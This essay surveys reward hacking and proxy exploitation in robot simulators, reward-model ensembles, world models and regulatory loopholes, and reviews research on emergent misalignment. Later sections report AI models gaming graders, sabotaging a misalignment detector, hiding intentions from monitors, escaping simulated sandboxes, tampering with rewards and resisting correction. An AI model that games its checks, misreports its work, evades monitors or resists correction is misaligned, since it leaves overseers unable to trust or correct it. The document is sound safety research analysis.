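Suppose the mug robot trains in five simulators, and its gripper never slips in one of them. The quick carry scores 9 in that simulator and 6.3 in the other four, for an average of 6.84. The careful carry scores 7.29 in all five, so the robot chooses it. If two of the simulators had the same fault, the quick carry would average 7.38 and the robot would wrongly choose it.

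If a designer used the lowest of the five scores, one accurate simulator would be enough to give the quick carry a score of 6.3. However, one simulator that wrongly gave a good action a low score could also rule that action out.

In domain randomisation, designers draw properties such as mass, friction and motor delay at random from chosen ranges, and train one policy to do well across the resulting simulators. In a reward-model ensemble, several reward models score each output, and the policy trains on a combination of their scores. With a plain average, both methods maximise

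Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ(π)

where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's score under the i-th proxy. They differ mainly in where the variety comes from. Simulators vary within ranges that an engineer has chosen, while reward models usually differ only in the random choices made during their training.

The benefit depends on how similar the errors are. If each proxy's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has a variance of

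ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging five proxies whose errors are independent and equal in variance reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single proxy. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five proxies reduces it only to 0.6 times, and adding more proxies cannot bring it below 0.5 times.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore and colleagues define simulation optimisation bias as

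b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ,ξ)]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and ξ for the physical properties of a randomly drawn simulator. The first term is the score that the best policy for n random simulators gets in those simulators, averaged over many such draws. The second is the best average score that any single policy could achieve over the whole range of simulators. By the maximum inequality, b is never negative.

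The expected bias cannot grow as the designer adds simulators. Take n + 1 simulators and leave out each one in turn, which gives n + 1 groups of n. A policy's average score over all the simulators equals the average of its scores over these groups. If each group could have its own best policy, the scores would be at least as high as with one policy for all of them. The best score on n + 1 simulators is therefore at most the average of the best scores on the groups of n, so

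E[max Ĵₙ₊₁(θ)] ≤ E[max Ĵₙ(θ)]

The second term of the bias does not depend on n, so the bias can only fall or stay the same.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person sitting in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which. The catapult is about to fire straight up, and the person can only adjust how far its spring extends. The aim is to fly as low as possible on average. The height is

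h = k(θ − x)²/(2mg)

where θ is the chosen extension, k the spring's stiffness, x its initial extension, m the person's mass and g the planet's gravity. An extension of 0.5 metres gives a height of zero on Mars, and 1.5 metres does the same on Venus. The planet is Venus with a probability of 70%, and the best compromise is about 1.25 metres, which gives an average height of 30.1 metres.

Each simulator reproduces one randomly drawn planet. With a single simulator, training finds the perfect setting for that planet, and the predicted height is zero. The table shows average heights calculated here from the paper's figures, assuming that training finds the best setting for the simulated planets.

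| Number of simulators | Predicted height (metres) | Actual height (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 35.9 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 31.1 |
| Unlimited | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Adding simulators makes the prediction less optimistic and improves the chosen setting. With 30 simulators, the bias falls to 0.9 metres. In the paper's version of the example, the optimiser also misses the best setting by a random amount, typically 15 centimetres, and the resulting flight is 4.2 metres higher than the best possible one. At that point, better optimisation would help more than adding more simulators.

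### A stopping rule and two real machines

In practice nobody knows the best achievable score, so Muratore and colleagues estimate how much a policy loses by comparing it with policies trained in other random simulators. Their method, SPOTA, repeats five steps:

1. It trains a candidate policy in a set of random simulators.
2. It draws 20 new sets of simulators and trains a reference policy in each, starting from the candidate.
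3. It runs the candidate in each reference policy's simulators, with the same starting positions and noise, and records how far the candidate falls short.
4. It resamples these shortfalls 1,000 times to estimate a 95% upper confidence limit on their average.
5. It stops if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it increases the number of simulators and starts again.

The comparison tends to overstate the candidate's loss, because each reference policy has trained in the simulators used to judge it. When poor training leaves a reference policy worse than the candidate, SPOTA looks for a better reference policy and counts the candidate's loss as zero if there is none. The rule requires much more simulation than training the candidate alone, which uses only about a fifth of the simulated experience with the published settings.

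Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to the plate's centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. For the plate, they varied the ball's mass, the friction, a response delay of up to 60 milliseconds and many other properties. Training stopped when the estimated limit on the loss was about 5% of the largest possible return for the plate and 6% for the pole.

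All the policies then ran on the real machines without further training. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only 2 trials with the plate and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases.

The successful methods included EPOpt, an earlier form of domain randomisation that concentrates on the hardest simulators and lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The results therefore support randomisation more than they support the rule. In simulation, EPOpt performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better in difficult ones, such as low friction.

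### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues adapted OpenAI's gold-model experiment to ensembles. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance. Suppose the models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score a second answer 2.5. The first answer, which the models disagree about, has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2, and by the average minus half the variance, 2.5 to 1.

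In tests that picked the best of 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. With noisy labels, heavy optimisation still lowered the gold score when the ensemble used the plain average, but not when it used either of the cautious combinations.

Under reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations alone reduced the fall in the gold score, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five models usually did about equally well.

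Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained T5, a language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. For each task, they then fine-tuned five reward models from each copy, giving 25 per size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models from different initial training runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the highest score to different outputs more than half the time.

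The researchers used the largest of these models to select summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary outputs of the reference policy. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning, and to 90% with one whose members differed in their initial training.

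The model that judged these summaries was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences. The ensembles also did better under this judge, but it revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse.

### Errors that all the proxies share

Ensembles did not stop policies from learning habits that all the reward models mistakenly rewarded. About half the answers from an assistant trained for helpfulness were lists, compared with roughly 8% of those in the preference data. Summarization models trained for quality wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied more from the original post, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

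Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. A penalty for disagreement is then close to zero where it is most needed. The experiment by Coste and colleagues was less likely to reveal this problem because its noisy labels were wrong at random, whereas human judges can share a preference, such as one for long answers.

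The same thing happens when every randomised simulator omits a physical effect. All the policies did worse on the real hardware than in simulation, and the gap was wider for the cart and pole than for the plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect that heavy wear on a plastic gear contributed. They had varied masses, motor constants and delays, but none of the simulators included gear wear. SPOTA's stopping rule could not detect this, because it assumes that the real machine lies within the simulated range.

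Much of the later work on ensembles has tried to reduce the computation they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three separate reward models with one that has three outputs, and reports less overoptimisation than with a single output. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models. It also cites a comparison in which giving each ensemble member its own small set of trainable parameters reduced reward hacking more than giving each member only a separate output.

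These designs save computation largely by sharing parts of a network or starting from the same one, which also limits diversity. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that two of the early efficient methods covered only reward models with the same initial training, so using less computation does not alone solve shared errors.

### Testing the policy and training again

An error that all the proxies share can persist until new information comes from outside them. Real trials can supply this information, because the policy tries the actions it overrates, as in online learning. For example, after its five lucky quick carries, the mug robot has a 65% chance of breaking a mug within the next ten. That breakage would lower the average recorded return to 7.2 or less, and the robot would switch to the careful carry.

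A world model can learn in the same way. When a policy tries to use a maze opening that exists only in the model, it hits a wall in the real maze. MBPO, the short-rollout method described earlier, collects such transitions throughout training. Muratore and colleagues also cite a method that combines new data with several proxies. It trains a policy in models drawn at random from a set and repeatedly refits the set to real data.

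For language models, developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. In the earlier example, response C won its only comparison by luck, and the policy then always chose it. New comparisons between C and the best response, A, would expose the error, because A would win 88% of them. Coste and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model.

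Engineers can use a robot's recorded movements to estimate the constants in a simulator. Muratore and colleagues describe two other ways to use real data. Chebotar and colleagues adjust the ranges from which they randomly draw the simulator's constants. Hanna and Stone change the robot's commands in simulation so that they have the same effects as the original commands on the real robot. In principle, this could compensate for effects missing from the simulator's equations, at least in situations the data cover. Both approaches need data from a real robot, which are expensive to collect.

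Testing the policy corrects overrated actions more reliably than underrated ones, because the policy tends to avoid actions with low scores. If a robot with the better gripper happened to break a mug on one of its first quick carries, it might never try another. Designers therefore need to make the policy try some actions with lower scores.

### Repairing a world model with preferences

Real trials can be dangerous or too expensive. *RENEW* proposes asking people which of two imagined movements looks more realistic, and training the world model on their answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling, but replaces an answer's reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to a sequence σ:

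ℓ(σ) = Σ ln p_θ(s′ | s, a)

For a single step, the predicted chance that a person prefers one outcome is its probability divided by the sum of the two outcomes' probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to passing through a wall and 10% to stopping at it. It then predicts a 10% chance that a person will find stopping more realistic. If the person picks stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

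The question must be about realism. If people are asked which robot solved the maze better, they might choose the one that went through the wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

RENEW uses an ensemble of three copies of the world model to choose its questions. It starts more of the imagined movements from states where the copies disagree, collects the answers, retrains the model and measures disagreement again. The paper compared this with random starting states in mazes of different sizes, using 1,600 answers in each case.

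| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The percentages are the share of transitions the model predicts correctly. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers to random questions made the model worse, while the same number of answers to RENEW's questions improved it.

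The answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, not from people, and the environments were small. Preferences also carry little information. In some environments, models trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match what a model could learn from 1,000 recorded transitions.

The main tests measured prediction accuracy, not how well a policy trained in the repaired model would perform. If a test covered 400 combinations of position and action, 97.2% accuracy would leave about 11 wrong, and one false opening on a short route could mislead a policy. RENEW may also miss errors that all three copies share, because it makes fewer queries where they agree.

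### A patch after every loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when each exploit leads to a new rule and training then resumes. They created 72 simulated systems of regulations. For 32, they took real rules, such as airline ticket terms and drug patent law, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40 contained planted loopholes, half of them in fictional worlds.

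Each round of training had four steps:

1. A language model read the rules, the existing patches and the scoring system, then wrote several strategies. Its instructions did not mention loopholes.
2. Another language model translated each strategy into actions from a hidden list, worked out their consequences under fixed rules and calculated a score.
3. Strategies that violated a patch received no reward. The others received more the higher they ranked, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
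4. The system turned each successful loophole into a written patch and added it to the rules for the next round.

After ten rounds, the trained model had rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of the removed amendments. The same model without training found 43% when it also received a growing list of patches. Training had no comparable lead over the best alternative method on the planted loopholes.

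In the airline case, the trained model proposed buying a cheap ticket with a connection at the real destination and skipping the last flight. It advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the end of the route. It also advised keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings, which would make the trick harder for the airline to detect.

The researchers extended training to 100 rounds for five of the systems.

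| Rules | Different loopholes found | Training step with the highest score | Attempts that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The highest scores came in the first half of training, so the patches appear to have limited what the model could gain. But the total number of loopholes kept growing. Later strategies for drug patents and credit cards kept the original trick but reworded it to fit the patches. Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to patches that prohibited the visible form of an exploit without removing what made it work.

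They conclude that finding and patching loopholes does not reach a stable state. The last column of the table makes this less certain, because in four of the five systems no attempt passed in the final round. The patches may have been close to stopping the exploits, or they may have become so restrictive that honest strategies failed too.

A KL penalty did not help. At five strengths on three of the systems, the model rediscovered between 67% and 73% of the amendments, compared with 70% without a penalty. When asked to review its own strategies, the model recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

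Language models also calculated the consequences and decided which loopholes matched real amendments. Their matching decisions agreed with human judgement in 93 of 100 cases. However, the scores do not measure what the strategies would achieve in the real world. The claim that loopholes became subtler is based on examples, so it is less well supported than the counts.

### When repeated correction works

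In a simple case, repeated testing is certain to find the best policy, as long as the proxy doesn't underrate it. Suppose there are finitely many policies, and in each round the designer measures the true return of the highest-scoring one and corrects its score, leaving the other scores unchanged. Eventually, the highest-scoring policy will be one that the designer has already measured. Its score is then correct and no other policy scores higher, so any better policy must be one that the proxy underrates.

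This argument fails for neural networks, because correcting one prediction can change many others. On Sokoban, for example, training on answers to random questions damaged predictions that had been correct. There may also be far too many policies to test, even if each correction is perfect.

The argument also assumes that the designer can measure the true return. If corrections depend on someone noticing a problem, the exploits left after repeated rounds will tend to be the ones that are hard to notice. Suppose a policy could use 90 obvious exploits and 10 subtle ones. In each round, a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding and removing each obvious exploit and a 10% chance of finding and removing each subtle one. On average, the reviewer finds 82 exploits in the first round. After three rounds about seven remain, nearly all of them subtle, and the fourth round finds fewer than one on average.

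This can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone, because training keeps rewarding whatever the reviewer missed. In this example, the number of exploits found per round falls by 99%, but the number that exist falls by only 93%. Removing 90% of the subtle ones would take 22 rounds, and an exploit that the reviewer can never recognise would remain indefinitely.

When the reward is correct, repeated correction is more promising for world models and offline value functions than for reward models and written rules, because acting in the real task can expose their errors. If a world model predicts an opening where there is a wall, a robot that tries to walk through will hit the wall. Correcting reward models and written rules depends on people or other models recognising what went wrong, and they can miss the same errors in every round.

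Patches also work better if they remove the reason an exploit earns a high reward. In the traffic simulation, a rule against parking on the ramp could lead a policy to crawl along it instead, but neither tactic would increase a reward based on everyone's commuting time. To check whether a patch worked, designers need a test that is not used in training, preferably with a judge trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they switched to such a judge.

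## How far the cases are one phenomenon

Training exploits errors in all five kinds of proxy, but some of those errors are much easier to fix than others. The degree of similarity between the cases matters because a developer who treats them as one phenomenon will expect a fix for one proxy to work for the rest.

### The case for unity

The broadest claim comes from a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which covers both wrong rewards and wrong transition models. Its test of whether a proxy reverses the order of two policies also makes sense for a value function. The same statistical effect, the optimizer's curse, applies to actions, outputs and policies trained in random simulators. Some remedies are also closely similar. Conservative Q-learning, which deals with offline value functions, and the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for flawed rewards both rely on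 the chi-squared divergence.

### The proxy compression account

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a common cause, which they call the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as its truth, tone and safety. Call these features z. An evaluator reduces them to a single score,

e(x,y) = C(z; x,y)

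where x is the prompt, y is the answer and C is a rule that discards information. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers whose faults the score misses. When developers repair the evaluator and resume training, the policy adapts to the repaired version.

Much of this restates Goodhart's law, but the hypothesis also predicts which exploits will appear. Because C discards information, it gives the same score to answers of different worth, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. Suppose a checker looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct. A model is right 60% of the time when it derives the answer honestly and 80% of the time when it guesses from familiar patterns and invents a derivation afterwards, so guessing earns a higher average reward (0.8 versus 0.6).

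The type of exploit should therefore depend on the type of evaluator. Models trained against a reward model built from human choices tend to learn padding and flattery, because people often favour long answers and agreement. A checker that scores only final answers doesn't reward flattery, but models trained against it can learn to invent reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also expect exploits to escalate as policies become more capable, from exploiting surface features to inventing reasoning, then to manipulating the judge and finally to altering tests or logs. They cite an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Success on the early tasks made later tampering with the reward more likely. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, says it shows what can happen "in principle". The researchers chose the order of the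 tasks, so the result is stronger evidence that learning one exploit makes others more likely than that exploits escalate with capability. Wang and colleagues also cite a test of twelve models in which the larger ones flattered users more, which suggests that more capable models still use simple exploits.

A further prediction is that repairs will redirect exploitation without ending it. Two results that Wang and colleagues review fit this. Retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. And when developers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Goodhart's law does not cover repeated repair. The prediction that repairs only redirect exploitation should fail when designers can measure the true return and have only a few policies to test.

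The hypothesis is less convincing as a claim that exploitation must happen. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimisation under such limits. Wahi objects that a single score can preserve the entire ranking a task needs, so compression alone does not show that exploitation must follow. For example, a proxy that adds a constant to every true reward has the wrong values but still leads to the right choices. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true return rose and then fell in only about a fifth of cases.

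Compression also explains some proxies better than others. A simulator that uses one friction value for both dusty and wet floors discards information. But the simulated swimmers that gained energy by twitching exploited an arithmetic error, and a value function can overrate an untried action even when every recorded reward is exact. The hypothesis therefore helps explain rewards and judges, but it does not unify all five proxies.

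### Where the proxies differ

Even in the formal theory, rewards and transition models differ in some cases. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so a mistaken reward can affect a policy's score but a mistaken prediction of the next state cannot.

The cases also differ in whether anyone can observe the intended objective. When a robot that learned to slide along simulated walls gets stuck in a real corridor, anyone watching can see the failure. There is no such visible failure when an assistant gives a persuasive but misleading answer, so OpenAI's experiment on overoptimisation needed a gold model. Trials of a robot can also mislead if the reward is faulty, as when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

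The effect of more data also differs between cases. Suppose a reward model overrates padded answers by 0.5 points because its judges like padding, and that having only n comparisons adds a typical error of 10/√n points. The total error is 1.5 points with 100 comparisons, 0.6 with 10,000 and 0.51 with a million. More comparisons nearly eliminate the second error but don't reduce the error from the judges' preference. A hand-written reward has only the kind of error that more data doesn't reduce, while an offline value function with correct rewards has mainly the kind that more data does reduce.

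Some errors exist before training starts, and others arise during it. An engineer could have found the sliding error by driving a simulated robot into a wall before training any policy. Inspecting an offline value function in advance would miss much of its error, which arises during training. Reward models fall in between, because they stay the same while developers optimise a policy against them but change if developers retrain them on the policy's new answers. Wahi separates adaptation to a fixed evaluator from cases where the evaluator also changes, and warns against assuming that a defence against one will work against the other.

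The last difference is whether the policy represents the proxy and reasons about it. The boat in CoastRunners did not need a concept of a score to circle for points, but language models can have one. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their graders would reward.

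Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training for its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also added many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty.

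| Proxy | Can a real trial reveal the error? | Can more data remove it? | When does the error arise? | Does the policy reason about the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward or test | Only if someone checks more than the score | No | Before training | Some language models do. |
| Reward model | Only if people or another model judge the outputs well | Partly, but shared biases of the judges remain | Before optimisation, and again at each retraining | Some language models do. |
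| Offline value function | Yes, if the reward is correct and a trial is safe | Yes, if the data cover the actions the policy prefers | Largely during training | Unlikely in a small control network |
| Physics simulator | Yes, under the same conditions | Partly, since data can correct constants but not supply missing equations | Before training | Unlikely in a small control network |
| World model | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes, if the data cover the places the policy goes | Before policy training, though the policy can move to where errors are larger | Unlikely in a small control network |

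The cases in the table seem to divide into errors about what is good and errors about what will happen. Real experience can correct the second kind, but the first requires a better standard for judging what is good. Reward models make both kinds of error, so methods from offline RL help them only up to a point.

### Exploits that a policy has never tried

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy must happen to try an exploit before training can reinforce it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular exploit, 100,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it. Developers who keep collecting human judgements may also be able to correct the reward model when the exploit first appears.

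An agent that can plan might not need such an accident. It could predict which outcomes the reward model would overrate and aim for one of them on its first attempt. If the result were irreversible, new judgements would come too late. The agent might also foresee that developers would correct the reward model, and it might try to stop them because the correction would lower its score under the current model.

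Planners in learned world models already find errors that have never been tried, and they do so in a simpler way. A planner can search thousands of imagined routes and choose an untested one through an opening that exists only in the model. It doesn't need to distinguish the model from the real world to do this. The real wall then stops the robot, but an agent exploiting a reward model might meet no such obstacle.

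The argument assumes that the reward model makes large errors far from its training data, and that the agent is trying to maximise the reward model's score. Better reward models might avoid those errors. Developers could also block unfamiliar outcomes without scoring them, though this would exclude good new outcomes too. Training does not guarantee that the agent will try to maximise the score.

### When learned cheating spreads

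Language models that learn to cheat in training can misbehave in unrelated situations. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints on how to manipulate its reward and then trained it in real programming environments.

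The model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks.

Training prompts that strictly prohibited reward hacking led to more misbehaviour elsewhere, while prompts that permitted it, an approach called inoculation prompting, led to much less. A likely explanation is that only a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate its own behaviour with breaking rules.

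Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their programming tasks had three known exploits, including ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the exploits but told the model not to use them. In another, the model learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 artificial documents.

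The table shows some of the most misaligned models. In one test the model had a chance to frame a colleague, and in another it had a chance to disrupt a system for monitoring AI.

| Model | How it learned of the exploits | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
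| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

With the prompt, models cheated consistently but did not consistently misbehave elsewhere. In the run that averaged 12.8%, almost 11 of those points came from the test about framing a colleague. A comparison model of the same kind, trained with the exploits removed, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In another version that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model misbehaved less after learning to cheat.

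Golechha and colleagues also found that models trained with a stronger KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models misbehaved less in other settings, perhaps because they had memorised the exploit without reasoning about it. A penalty meant to limit proxy exploitation could therefore make the exploitation harder to detect.

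Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so cheating was the way to pass. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompts, the model still cheated but misbehaved about as little on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so it is uncertain how widely the prompts help.

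Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 artificial documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The documents had already raised misbehaviour on the monitoring test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

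A model's stated view of cheating therefore does not reliably predict what it will learn from cheating. In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions did lead cheating models to adopt those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment used more realistic training. Researchers trained a large model on 80 company environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that quality reviews had found exploitable. They then placed the model in simulated security tests, where another language model generated the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

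The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This makes the extra training the likely cause, but the comparison does not separate the effect of cheating from the training's other effects. Versions of the same 80 environments with the flaws repaired would be a closer control, like the repaired tasks that Jose and Stastny used. Anthropic's announcement also does not report how often the behaviour occurred.

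The experiment is also more extreme than normal training. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over a tenth for problems including broken tasks and reward hacking. The company suspects that such flaws partly caused incidents in which its models entered real computer systems during security tests. When it later assessed those incidents, it could not identify a single root cause.

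All of these experiments used language models, so they don't show whether anything similar happens with simulators or value functions. It may not, because associations play a role in the effect. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about cheating and the kinds of people who cheat, while a controller with 1,088 parameters that learns to put out fireballs inside a world model has no such associations. *Countdown-Code* shows that cheating can carry over to new tasks, and a robot might likewise keep sliding along walls in a new building, but this would be a transferred skill without any change in how the robot behaves towards people.

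Robot policies built on language models would make a good test. Researchers could train one policy in a video model with exploitable errors and another in a corrected version, then compare how the two policies answer questions unrelated to robotics.

### Two neighbouring problems

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Both can occur alongside it, but they have different causes and remedies.

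In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward can be correct. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the policy often ran past it to the end. It had learned to move right, which had worked just as well in training.

The CoinRun failure differs from proxy exploitation because the policy receives no reward when it ignores the moved coin. The boat in CoastRunners kept collecting points while it failed to race. A better reward would not have helped in CoinRun, because the policy needed training levels with the coin in other places. Both problems can occur in one model. Claude Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer may have earned reward in tasks that had a reviewer, and the habit then spread to tasks without one.

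Reward tampering changes the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish changing the reward function from corrupting the information it receives. The boat did neither, since the game awarded points exactly as its programmers intended. A language model that rewrites its tests does change the process that produces its reward.

Whether reward tampering is a form of reward hacking depends on what counts as the environment. If a model can edit the scoring script, a designer could treat the script as part of the environment and the edit as another action that earns reward. Tampering is then one form of reward hacking. The separate name is still useful, because file permissions can protect a script from tampering but will not correct a script that measures the wrong thing.

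Everitt and colleagues also studied agents that evaluate future plans with their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards, because it evaluates the replacement with the current function. It can still exploit any errors in the current function.

### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

The argument about planning agents assumed that the agent wants a high score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting policy need not care about reward. A robot rewarded for putting away mugs might come to value tidy mugs, the movement of its arm or something else that coincided with reward in training. If it never tampered with its reward during training, reward never strengthened a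 desire to do so.

In later essays, Turner argued that alignment does not necessarily require a grader without exploitable errors. Such errors are most dangerous when a system searches for whatever the grader will score highest. An agent that cares about tidy mugs has no reason to look for a picture that fools its mug detector, because the picture would not tidy any mugs. On this view, developers should try to shape what the agent values, and an imperfect reward may be good enough for that.

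Results from inoculation prompting give this argument some support. The models trained by Jose and Stastny learned to cheat with or without the prompts, but the two groups behaved very differently in other settings, so the rewarded behaviour alone did not determine what the models learned.

The main reply to Turner is that a policy can exploit a proxy without wanting reward. Training made the boat circle because circling scored well, whatever the policy represented internally. Turner's claim about motives therefore does not affect most of the evidence on proxy exploitation. It bears mainly on whether a trained policy will look for new exploits.

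Another reply is that some policies may come to pursue reward anyway. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model that understands its training could score higher by working out what its raters reward than by being consistently honest. OpenAI's reports of models reasoning about their graders are consistent with this, as is the strong motivation to score well that Anthropic saw after training on exploitable environments. But OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Neither company's result shows that most trained models are motivated to seek reward.

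The type of system also matters. Q-learning selects the action with the highest estimated value, and a planner selects the route with the highest predicted return. These systems maximise their proxies by design, so Turner's distinction does little to rule out proxy exploitation in them. A language model trained by policy gradient has no built-in maximisation step. Whether it searches for high scores depends on what it has learned, which developers have to find out by testing it.
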